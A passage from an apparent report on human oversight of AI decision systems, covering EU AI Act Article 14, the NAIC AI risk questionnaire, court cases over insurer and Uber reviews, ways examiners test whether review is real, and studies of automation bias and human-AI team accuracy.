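| Power to stop | The written procedure for stopping the system | Stop the system halfway through a batch and see what happens to the remaining applicants |

The trial on interpretation is especially important when a language model writes the explanations. Suppose the system attributes an applicant's low score to a lack of management experience. If the assessor adds ten years of management to the CV and the score doesn't change, the explanation was probably wrong, and a recruiter who relied on it would have misunderstood how the system scored the applicant. Punzi and colleagues warn that explanations written by language models may be unreliable and ask providers to document how they deal with this.

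The provider may not be able to answer every question. Many recruitment companies buy access to another company's language model, and the Act entitles them only to fairly general information about it, while the model's developer gives fuller technical documentation to the authorities. The recruitment company remains legally responsible for the finished system, so it may have to vouch for a score that it can't fully explain. Punzi and colleagues suggest negotiating for more information in the contract, although a small software company has little bargaining power with a large AI developer.

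The questions from Punzi and colleagues are also demanding for a small provider, and a company could answer all of them at length without improving its product. The researchers leave it to future studies to measure how well the questions work.

### How effective is "effective"?

The main criticism of Article 14 is that it requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively" but gives no threshold. Baum and Laux acknowledge that setting one is difficult because there is no objective measure of "safe enough" and the result depends on the technology, the person and the setting. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the first draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to appoint competent people with authority, but it still doesn't define successful oversight.

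Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 100 suitable applicants. Recruiters reinstate 30 of them but reject 40 suitable people whom the software had shortlisted. The log contains 70 overrides, which looks like active oversight, but the number of suitable people rejected has risen from 100 to 110.

Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding levels. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, they identify its errors and decide whether to override them. At the highest, they correct its errors and leave its good decisions alone, so that people and AI together perform better than either would alone. The recruiters in the example found 30 errors but fell well short of the highest level. This definition is clearly better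 than counting overrides, but it doesn't settle which level the law requires.

Defenders of the current wording can reply that no single threshold would suit every system. Missing one error in ten might be tolerable in a program that suggests interview questions but unacceptable in an insulin pump. Article 14 therefore requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk. A fixed threshold could also encourage providers to pass by testing overseers on easy errors.

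Another reply is that no single overseer has to catch everything. Gaube and colleagues recommend separate layers of oversight: some people watch individual outputs, others look for patterns across many decisions, and others check legal compliance. A recruiter may not notice that hiring software undervalues degrees from one country, but an analyst comparing thousands of scores could. Baum and Laux add that a second layer is particularly useful when the front-line overseer also helps run the process.

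These replies justify having no single threshold for all systems, but they don't explain why a provider shouldn't set one for its own system. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to choose and justify numerical thresholds for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but none of their 40 questions about oversight asks what share of the system's errors overseers should catch. A recruitment company could set such a target, measure recruiters against it in a trial and give the result to its customers. The final version of prEN 18229-1 could require this without prescribing the same figure for everyone.

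## How do examiners and courts test whether review was real?

Examiners and judges rarely see a reviewer at work, so they must reconstruct what happened from logs, statistics, internal documents and testimony, often years after the decision. US insurance regulators have started to write down what their examiners should look for. Courts have faced the same problem in lawsuits over refused health claims and closed driver accounts.

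### The insurance commissioners' model bulletin

State regulators supervise most insurance in the United States and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC can't make law, but it writes model texts for states to adopt. In December 2023 it approved a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

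The bulletin states that existing insurance laws apply to decisions made with AI. It calls for each insurer to keep a written program for governing AI, with controls that match the risk to consumers. That risk depends partly on how much people take part in the final decision, so an insurer whose software rejects claims by itself needs stricter controls than one whose adjusters decide. This gives insurers a reason to overstate their adjusters' role.

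Examiners can compare such descriptions with the insurer's records. Insurance Journal's *NAIC Releases Highly Anticipated Draft Model Bulletin on Insurers’ AI Use* (2023) reports that the records listed in the July 2023 draft included due diligence on outside AI vendors, the vendors' contracts and audits of their compliance. The draft also called for vendors to accept inspection by 50 state insurance departments, which became one of the disputed points. Access to vendors matters for human review because a vendor's software may hold the only record of who approved a refusal and when.

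### A questionnaire for examiners

The bulletin left examiners without a common set of questions, so an NAIC working group wrote one. It began as the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and became the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in the summer of 2026. Examiners can use it when they check how an insurer treats customers (a market conduct examination) or whether it is financially sound. It has four optional parts, called exhibits:

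- Exhibit A counts the AI systems in each area of the business and identifies models that directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact.
- Exhibit B covers the insurer's program for governing AI, either as a narrative or as a checklist.
- Exhibit C collects details of high-risk models, including their limitations and how the insurer tests them.
- Exhibit D covers the data that the models use.

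An examiner may stop after Exhibit A if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk tasks.

Twelve states tried the questionnaire between March and September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to minutes published by NAIC (2026), most chose between one and ten insurers and two chose more than ten, which implies at least 32 inquiries. The states selected more property, casualty and life insurers than health insurers, so the pilot was a limited test of the questionnaire on refusals of care, which have caused most of the litigation.

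Some states added the questionnaire to examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate survey, according to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026). States could also change the questions, which made the pilot more useful for improving the form than for comparing insurers.

### The questions about human review

The working group published version 5.0 on August 31. The narrative form of Exhibit B, reproduced by NAIC (2026), requires insurers to discuss each use of AI that directly affects consumers. They must state "whether there is a human in the loop", whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how they find and resolve errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system.

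Examiners can learn more by comparing an insurer's answers than by considering each one alone. Suppose an insurer reports that an adjuster reviews every refused claim, that the system handles 200,000 claims a year, and that the number of adjusters fell from 40 to 10 when the system was introduced. An examiner who might have accepted the first answer by itself can then ask how 10 adjusters review what 40 used to.

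The checklist form of Exhibit B covers employee training, consumer complaints and vendors, but it has no equivalent question. A regulator who sent only the version 5.0 checklist would have had to add a question about human review.

Exhibit C requires insurers to classify each high-risk model by its role. A model may *automate* a decision, *augment* it by suggesting an answer to the person who decides, or *support* that person with information. Models that automate or augment decisions both count as having a direct consumer impact, so an insurer can't avoid the questions by having a clerk confirm each output.

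Insurers set their own criteria for which models are high-risk, and an insurer might rate a claims model as moderate-risk because a person checks its output. To prevent this, the draft has regulators look at *inherent risk*, the risk before any controls. The insurer should therefore rate the model as if nobody reviewed its output.

Version 7.0, released in November, has fuller guidance on human review, especially for AI agents. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) summarizes three things for regulators to consider:

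- whether the reviewer can in practice overturn a decision, change it or pass it to someone more senior, and whether the insurer's records show this happening;
- whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate the tool's performance;
- whether the design of the review process supports effective oversight, and whether measures such as override and escalation rates can show that it works.

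This is much better than asking whether there is a human in the loop, because an insurer can simply answer "yes" to that. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that "a human in the loop" was the most consistent answer insurers gave to questions about AI governance. Most gave it in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation to support it.

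Imsirovic suggested that an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. Failing to find one is a bad sign, but a single example proves very little, since the insurer may have picked the only such case out of 100,000. The example would be stronger evidence if the examiner chose the files. AM Best has not made providing an example a condition for a good rating, and Imsirovic stressed that the presentation didn't change AM Best's criteria.

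Version 7.0 also pairs examiners' questions with requests for supporting documents throughout its exhibits, so examiners need not rely on insurers' word alone. Several commenters proposed formal rules on what counts as sufficient evidence, but the working group declined to add them and referred examiners to the NAIC's existing handbooks. Two examiners could therefore reach different conclusions about the same reviewer's log.

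### Industry objections and the November vote

Insurers' trade associations criticized the project from the start. One December 2025 letter, in a collection published by NAIC, called for eliminating Exhibit D entirely because it would create a burdensome manual process. The working group kept the exhibit but, in version 7.0, limited it to data used in high-risk models.

At the March 2026 meeting, a representative of property and casualty insurers also asked whether regulators would keep answers to the questionnaire confidential. The Pennsylvania and Iowa commissioners replied that they would use it under examination powers that preserve confidentiality. This may make insurers more candid, but policyholders will not learn how often a company's reviewers disagree with its software's outputs.

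The longest argument was over *generalized linear models*, statistical formulas that insurers have long used to set prices and wanted to leave out. Version 7.0 lets regulators exclude some or all of them, along with other predictive models such as rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight. That reasoning works for pricing formulas, which insurers file with the state. But a rate filing doesn't show how many claims a program flagged for refusal because two codes didn't match, or who looked at those claims.

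The working group refused some other requests. It kept Exhibit B's questions about employees' unsanctioned use of AI, although insurers complained that these could cover routine office tools. The questions matter for human review because if an adjuster pastes a claim into a public chatbot and copies the answer, the insurer's log will still list the adjuster as an independent reviewer.

The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's national meeting on November 14 to 17. Legal 500's article, dated November 18, describes the adoption as planned and does not report a vote. Adoption would not create a new legal duty, so an examiner who finds that reviewers never open a file must still identify an existing law that the insurer broke, such as a ban on unfair claims practices or one of the state laws that require a clinician to review refusals.

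State bank supervisors have taken a similar approach. Their AI framework, which Alabama's banking department will use in examinations from 2027, also creates no new requirements (National Law Review, *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*, 2026).

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known figure on human review dates from March 2023, when ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through a system called PxDx. The journalists had seen internal records showing that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", flags a claim when the code for the test or treatment is not an accepted match for the code for the patient's diagnosis. A company doctor can then sign off the refusals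 in batches.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures. Although the patient can still end up with the bill, Cigna said that nobody goes without care because of the review, since it happens after treatment.

The total time is easy to calculate:

300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed:

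300,000 claims × 5 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes = 25,000 hours

The first total is about two and a half weeks of work for one doctor. The second would take more than 70 doctors working full time for the whole two months. Cigna would therefore have needed many more doctors and a very different process to have someone read each patient's file.

If the journalists' average of 1.2 seconds per claim is accurate, it is strong evidence that doctors did not read most of the files, because nobody can open a medical record and compare it with a coverage policy in that time. An average can hide variation. For example, the doctors could have spent two minutes on each of 3,000 claims and no time on the other 297,000, but 99 percent of the refusals would still have had no individual review.

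The figure can't show that the refusals were wrong. If Cigna's policy excludes a test for a particular diagnosis, and the codes for both are correct, five minutes of reading might lead to the same decision. A doctor might also have examined the rule carefully before applying it to a batch. Reviewing only the rule may be sensible for a cheap blood test, but the doctor would miss a patient whose record contains a second diagnosis that justifies the test.

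Whether reviewing the rule was enough depends on what Cigna had promised. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in California, members of employer health plans argued that their plans required a medical director to decide medical necessity. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, finding it plausible that leaving the decision to PxDx conflicted with the plans' wording. The judge considered only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and did not decide how the doctors had worked.

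Cigna's statement that PxDx is not AI is a weak defense against this claim, because an insurer breaks its promise that a medical director will decide if either a simple table of codes or a language model decides instead. The statement could help Cigna more in an examination, because version 7.0 of the NAIC questionnaire lets regulators exclude rule-based systems. An examiner who excluded them might never ask about a tool that works as Cigna describes PxDx.

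### What discovery can reach in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The parties in the lawsuit over Gene Lokken's care disagree about whether UnitedHealth's physicians decided for themselves or had to follow nH Predict's estimate, not about how fast they reviewed cases. A doctor's signature on each refusal is consistent with both accounts.

*Discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, can help to separate a tool's design from its purpose. The March 2026 order covers documents on both. Design documents could show whether the tool took account of circumstances such as a patient living alone. Evidence about its purpose is harder to obtain from outside, because it tends to be in internal plans and instructions that patients never see.

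The individual decisions would also help show whether review was real. Suppose the tool projected 17 days for each of 200 patients, and the insurer stopped paying on day 17 for 190 of them. If the records showed that those 190 patients recovered at very different rates, the pattern would support the plaintiffs. Physicians' notes explaining why each patient was ready to leave would support UnitedHealth, especially if they contained details that the tool did not have.

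The surviving claims concern who made the decisions, so UnitedHealth can't win just by proving that nH Predict was accurate. The tool's accuracy may still affect how much the patients lost.

### The Labor Department's case against UMR

The US Department of Labor enforces the federal law on employers' health plans, including the self-insured plans that state insurance rules generally don't cover. In July 2023 it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for such plans. The department alleged that UMR had denied emergency room claims based on diagnosis codes, without considering whether a reasonable person with the patient's symptoms would have sought emergency care. It also alleged that, for a time, UMR denied every claim for urine drug screening without checking whether the test was medically necessary. UMR later settled for about $20 million.

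The lawsuit did not depend on AI, but the same method of proof would work for an AI system. If a company refuses every claim in a category, an investigator has good reason to doubt that anyone considered the claims individually, even without a log of reviewers' time. The inference is much weaker if the company refuses 90 percent of them, since most claims in a category may be unjustified. It fails if the plan excludes the whole category, because no claim in it needs individual judgment.

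The department can demand records without waiting for a patient to appeal. This is a significant advantage in self-insured plans, where an employee whose claim is denied may have lost too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

### The Amsterdam court and Uber's reviewers

European courts have addressed this question through data protection law. Several drivers in the UK and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where its European business is based, after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They argued that software had made the decisions, which would give them rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a district court accepted this in 2021.

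The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not adequately explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and there was no sign they had discussed the allegations with the drivers. The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. In a companion case, it applied similar reasoning to automated decisions such as assigning trips and setting fares. In October 2023, another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not properly complying.

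The appeal court found that Uber, which had all the relevant records, had not proved its account. It did not find that the reviewers in Kraków were incompetent or that the drivers were innocent. The American plaintiffs in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases have a harder task, because they must obtain the company's records and use them to prove their own account. A company with poor records could therefore lose in Amsterdam even if its reviewers were diligent, and might win in Minnesota, where the court is hearing *Lokken*, even if they were careless.

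The Dutch data protection authority has since drafted guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful, which it put out for consultation in March 2025. The guidance covers the reviewer, the design of the technology, the process around the decision and the organization's governance. Under the draft, a reviewer must be able to weigh everything relevant, including facts that the algorithm did not consider. The authority also warns about time pressure and confusing screens, so an organization that trains its reviewers well can still fall short if it gives them 30 seconds per case or hides the data behind the result.

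### How long reviewers take and how often they disagree

Time per case is most useful for ruling out careful review, as in the Cigna case. A long time is much weaker evidence of careful review, because a screen may stay open for six minutes while the reviewer answers email. A firm that knows examiners look at timings can also program the "approve" button to stay inactive for a minute, which lengthens the recorded times whether or not reviewers read the cases.

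An examiner can learn more by comparing review times with the length of each file than by looking at the average time. A specialist may need only 40 seconds to confirm a routine one-page request, but a complicated medical history could take half an hour. Reviewers who spend 40 seconds on both are probably not reading the longer files.

Override rates are even easier to misread, because a low rate may mean that the tool is good or that reviewers are inattentive. Suppose two insurers each process 1,000 AI outputs, and reviewers at both change 20 of them. Both insurers have an override rate of 2%, but one may have a good tool and the other inattentive reviewers.

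| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the tool | 20 | 200 |
| Errors corrected by reviewers | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 180 |
| Override rate | 2 percent | 2 percent |

Insurer A's reviewers found every error and Insurer B's found one in ten, but an examiner who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the two insurers apart. The examiner would need an independent expert to recheck a sample of the 980 outputs that reviewers left unchanged.

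A high override rate may also be a bad sign. The tool may be poor, or reviewers may be replacing good recommendations with worse ones. Some overrides are trivial, such as correcting a date, and an insurer could inflate its rate by counting them together with changes to the decision itself. Examiners should therefore ask what changed and in whose favor. Reviewers who often turn approvals into refusals but never the reverse disagree with the software without protecting patients.

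A change in the override rate can be more informative than its level. If overrides fall from 8 percent to 1 percent in six months and the vendor hasn't improved the model, the reviewers may have stopped checking its outputs. At the NAIC meeting in March, Scott Kosnoff of the law firm Faegre Drinker called this "human drift", in which people under stress or short of time cut corners and come to rely too much on machines.

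### What reviewers may do, know and see

Most organizations can produce a document that gives reviewers authority to overrule the AI, but it doesn't show how hard that authority is to use. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a written explanation and a call to a manager, a busy reviewer will tend to agree. An examiner can try both actions on screen and count the steps. The examiner can also check whether managers reversed earlier overrides.

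Reviewers who never override the AI don't necessarily lack the authority to, because they may never have needed to use it. Interviews can help, though employees may be reluctant to criticize their employer, especially if a manager is in the room.

Training records are similarly weak evidence, because a certificate can show that a reviewer attended a course on automation bias two years ago but not that they can recognize a bad output today. Professional qualifications are stronger evidence, but they may not fit the case under review. A licensed dermatologist may satisfy a rule that requires a physician, but may know little about when a stroke patient can safely leave rehabilitation.

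Expertise can also fade after an insurer adopts AI. Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative at the NAIC, warned the working group that organizations lose the knowledge of people who used to do the work manually. A claims adjuster who spent ten years assessing roof damage can judge an AI's estimate, but a successor who has only ever seen the AI's estimates may not be able to, even with the same job title and certificate.

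Reviewers also need access to the evidence behind the output. System permissions show whether they could open the full file, and access logs show whether they did. But a reviewer may open a file without reading it, or may see the essential pages in another program without opening the file. An examiner should also check whether the reviewer opened the record itself or only an AI-written summary. The order of events can settle some of these doubts, since a medical record that the reviewer opened only after issuing the refusal did not inform the decision.

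### Logs, targets and planted errors

A log is usually better evidence than a witness's memory, because the system creates it at the time of the decision. But it normally shows only which account was used to press a button, and colleagues may share that account or a script may control it. If 500 refusals give the same reasons word for word, the reviewers probably pasted them. But varied, well-written reasons are no longer a reliable sign of individual thought, because a language model can produce 500 different explanations in minutes.

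A missing log does not settle whether the review was real. The reviewer may have worked carefully on paper, or the company may have deleted its records after the usual retention period. Which side loses then depends mainly on who has the burden of proof, as the Uber drivers' case shows.

Performance targets can reveal pressure on reviewers that logs don't record. A quota of 400 cases in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each, even if the company's manual requires thorough review. naviHealth had a target of keeping rehabilitation within 1 percent of the projected days. For a single patient with a 17-day projection, that would leave a margin of about four hours. If the target applied to the total for hundreds of patients, a nurse could extend one stay by five days when another ended five days early. An examiner therefore needs to know how the company calculated the target and whether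 it punished people for missing it.

A company without written targets may still pressure reviewers through bonuses, promotions or a constant backlog. But the existence of a target doesn't prove that it affected a particular decision, because the reviewer may have ignored it.

None of these records directly measures whether a reviewer would notice a mistake. An organization can test this by adding outputs it knows to be wrong to reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. An insurer could insert a recommendation to refuse surgery that ignores a letter in the file, but it would need a reliable way to stop the refusal from reaching a real patient.

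Planted errors are the best of these tests, but the organization that designs them can make them too easy. A reviewer who notices a pregnancy test billed to an 80-year-old man may miss a plausible refusal based on an outdated scan. Reviewers may also be more alert if they know about the test, or if planted errors are much more common than real ones. An examiner should ask who chose the errors and whether they resemble mistakes the system has made.

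Small tests give imprecise results. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. A firm could narrow that range by combining results from many reviewers, but the combined rate would hide any reviewer who catches almost nothing.

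## Does human review catch AI errors?

Reviewers catch some AI errors, miss others and sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one. Whether review makes decisions more accurate therefore depends on the AI as well as the reviewer, since someone who improves the results of a poor system can introduce more errors than they correct when reviewing a good one.

### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The errors that remain after review are the AI's uncorrected ones plus the reviewer's new ones:

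final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The table shows the results of this formula for a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors (d = 50 percent) and introduces errors into 2 percent of its correct outputs (f = 2 percent).

| AI's error rate | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 300 | 150 | 14 | 164 |
| 10 percent | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
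| 3.8 percent | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 2 percent | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Review cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, but raises it from 2 percent to about 3 percent. A better AI leaves the reviewer fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. The break-even point is where the final error rate equals the AI's own:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f = e

(1 − e)f = ed

e = f ÷ (d + f) = 2 ÷ 52 = about 3.8 percent

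Human review removes the most errors when the AI is least accurate, but it doesn't make an inaccurate system safe. If an AI is wrong 30 percent of the time, 164 of every 1,000 decisions would still be wrong after review.

The formula assumes that all errors are equally serious and that d and f are fixed. But a reviewer who hasn't seen an error for weeks may stop looking, which would lower d and raise the break-even point. Correcting an error also requires finding the right answer, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

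An organization that wants to know whether its reviewers help needs to estimate both how often they catch errors (d) and how often they change correct outputs (f). Planting errors for reviewers to find measures only d. To estimate f, someone has to recheck the outputs that reviewers changed and count how many were originally correct.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wanted. One group had access to the original recommendations, and the other had access to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

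The physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors.

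The trial report attributes the difference to automation bias. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from correct advice helping the first group rather than wrong advice harming the second.

Experience offers some protection against AI errors. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. However, the researchers controlled the suggestions, and radiologists might soon stop trusting a real tool that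 was wrong in 30 percent of cases.

Experiments with planted errors can't show whether the AI does more good than harm overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both the benefit and the harm. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone. The physicians then saw the answers and cited sources from an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own answers.

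The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own errors and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65 percent of the time, so these doctors were not simply deferring to the AI.

Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that a source did. These numbers are small, but they point to a weakness in a common safeguard. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software, for example, depends on letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, but a source that seems to support a wrong recommendation can persuade them to accept it.

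In Chanda and colleagues' data, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The physicians were more accurate with its help than without it, but less accurate than if they had copied every answer. They corrected 34 percent of CORA's errors and changed 10 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24 percent of the time, and CORA was wrong 12.5 percent of the time.

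The AI's score may overstate its ability, since the questions came from public test collections that its underlying model could have seen in training. On open-ended questions drawn from newer case reports, CORA with the same family of model answered only 62 percent correctly. If an AI performed like that in a clinic, these reviewers would make its answers more accurate overall, provided they fixed wrong answers and changed right ones to wrong at the same rates as before.

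### Recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study

Reviewers can also make decisions worse by following the AI too little. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

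The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". They measured how well the applicants would work by having them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They measured whether the applicants would repay a loan by lending them money that tripled in value and letting them decide how much to return. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. A "generic" model used the applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

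Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair model's recommendations, and a third had the generic model's. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

The warning made no measurable difference, as participants were equally likely to follow either model. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation.

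The AI still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, participants slightly favored women over men with similar characteristics. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model, which favored men, reversed it. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. With either model, participants continued to favor the kinds of applicants they had said they preferred at the start.

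Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, and that their participants showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. This suggests caution about training that only teaches people to distrust AI, because a recruiter who learned to override the fair model more often would have had more opportunities to apply their own prejudices.

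The experiment compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, but not with an AI that made the decisions alone. Since participants ignored much of the generic model's advice, they may have discriminated less than the model would have by itself. Participants also earned only a few euros each and never met an applicant, so they had less reason to think hard than a recruiter who must work with the person they hire.

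In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If a company's AI reflects the company's preferences, a reviewer with that attitude will probably not correct the AI's bias.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the largest early attempt to combine the evidence. It analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

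Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI performed better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is conventionally small, and 0.5 is medium.

The average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The AI had the same accuracy in both:

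| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73 percent | 81 percent | 90 percent |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73 percent | 55 percent | 69 percent |

With human review, an AI error rate of 27 percent fell to 10 percent in one task but rose to 31 percent in another, detecting fake hotel reviews. The AI's error rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether review is worthwhile. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI.

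Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The same three researchers later reported results for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026). They used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier study. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

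The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made unnoticed errors. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many must concern weaker models than those available in late 2026.

Trials with doctors fit this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two later trials in which AI helped physicians, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. One reason may be that people give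 the AI's answer too little weight. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a study by Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists underweighted them.

Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two alone sets a demanding standard, since an organization often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software will be better at a new task. If it relies on the wrong one, the results could be much worse than if it had combined them. A hospital can find out by testing the AI, its doctors and the combination on the same past cases before deciding who should review what.

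### Green's argument against oversight mandates

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasized that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all three approaches share two flaws.

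The first flaw in policies that require human review is that they assume people can find an algorithm's mistakes, an ability most people lack. A government usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts something better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its errors, which is harder than making the predictions themselves. London police who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. US judges have often departed from algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but frequently to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and more often when the defendant was Black.

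The second flaw is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a faulty facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief both blamed the officers, with the chief citing sloppy investigative work. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls someone in the officers' position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish that refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

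Green wants to replace this reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the plan and a democratic process had approved it.

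The argument is more convincing about the second flaw, because that flaw would remain even if reviewers were fairly good at catching errors. A police department that knows its system is nearly always wrong should stop using it, however many errors its detectives can catch. The table at the start of this section supports the same conclusion, since 164 errors remained after review when the AI made 300.

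The first flaw is less decisive. A reviewer who misses half the errors is unreliable by most standards but still reduces an error rate of 10 percent by about a third. Green cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green also acknowledges that better design could improve oversight, and that the size of the improvement is unknown.

Institutional oversight has costs too. A small town may not be able to afford a study of its own reviewers, and another town's study may not apply if that town's staff have more experience or lighter workloads. A legislature could require local evidence only for the decisions that can do the most harm, or have a central agency run the tests.

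### Better conditions for reviewers

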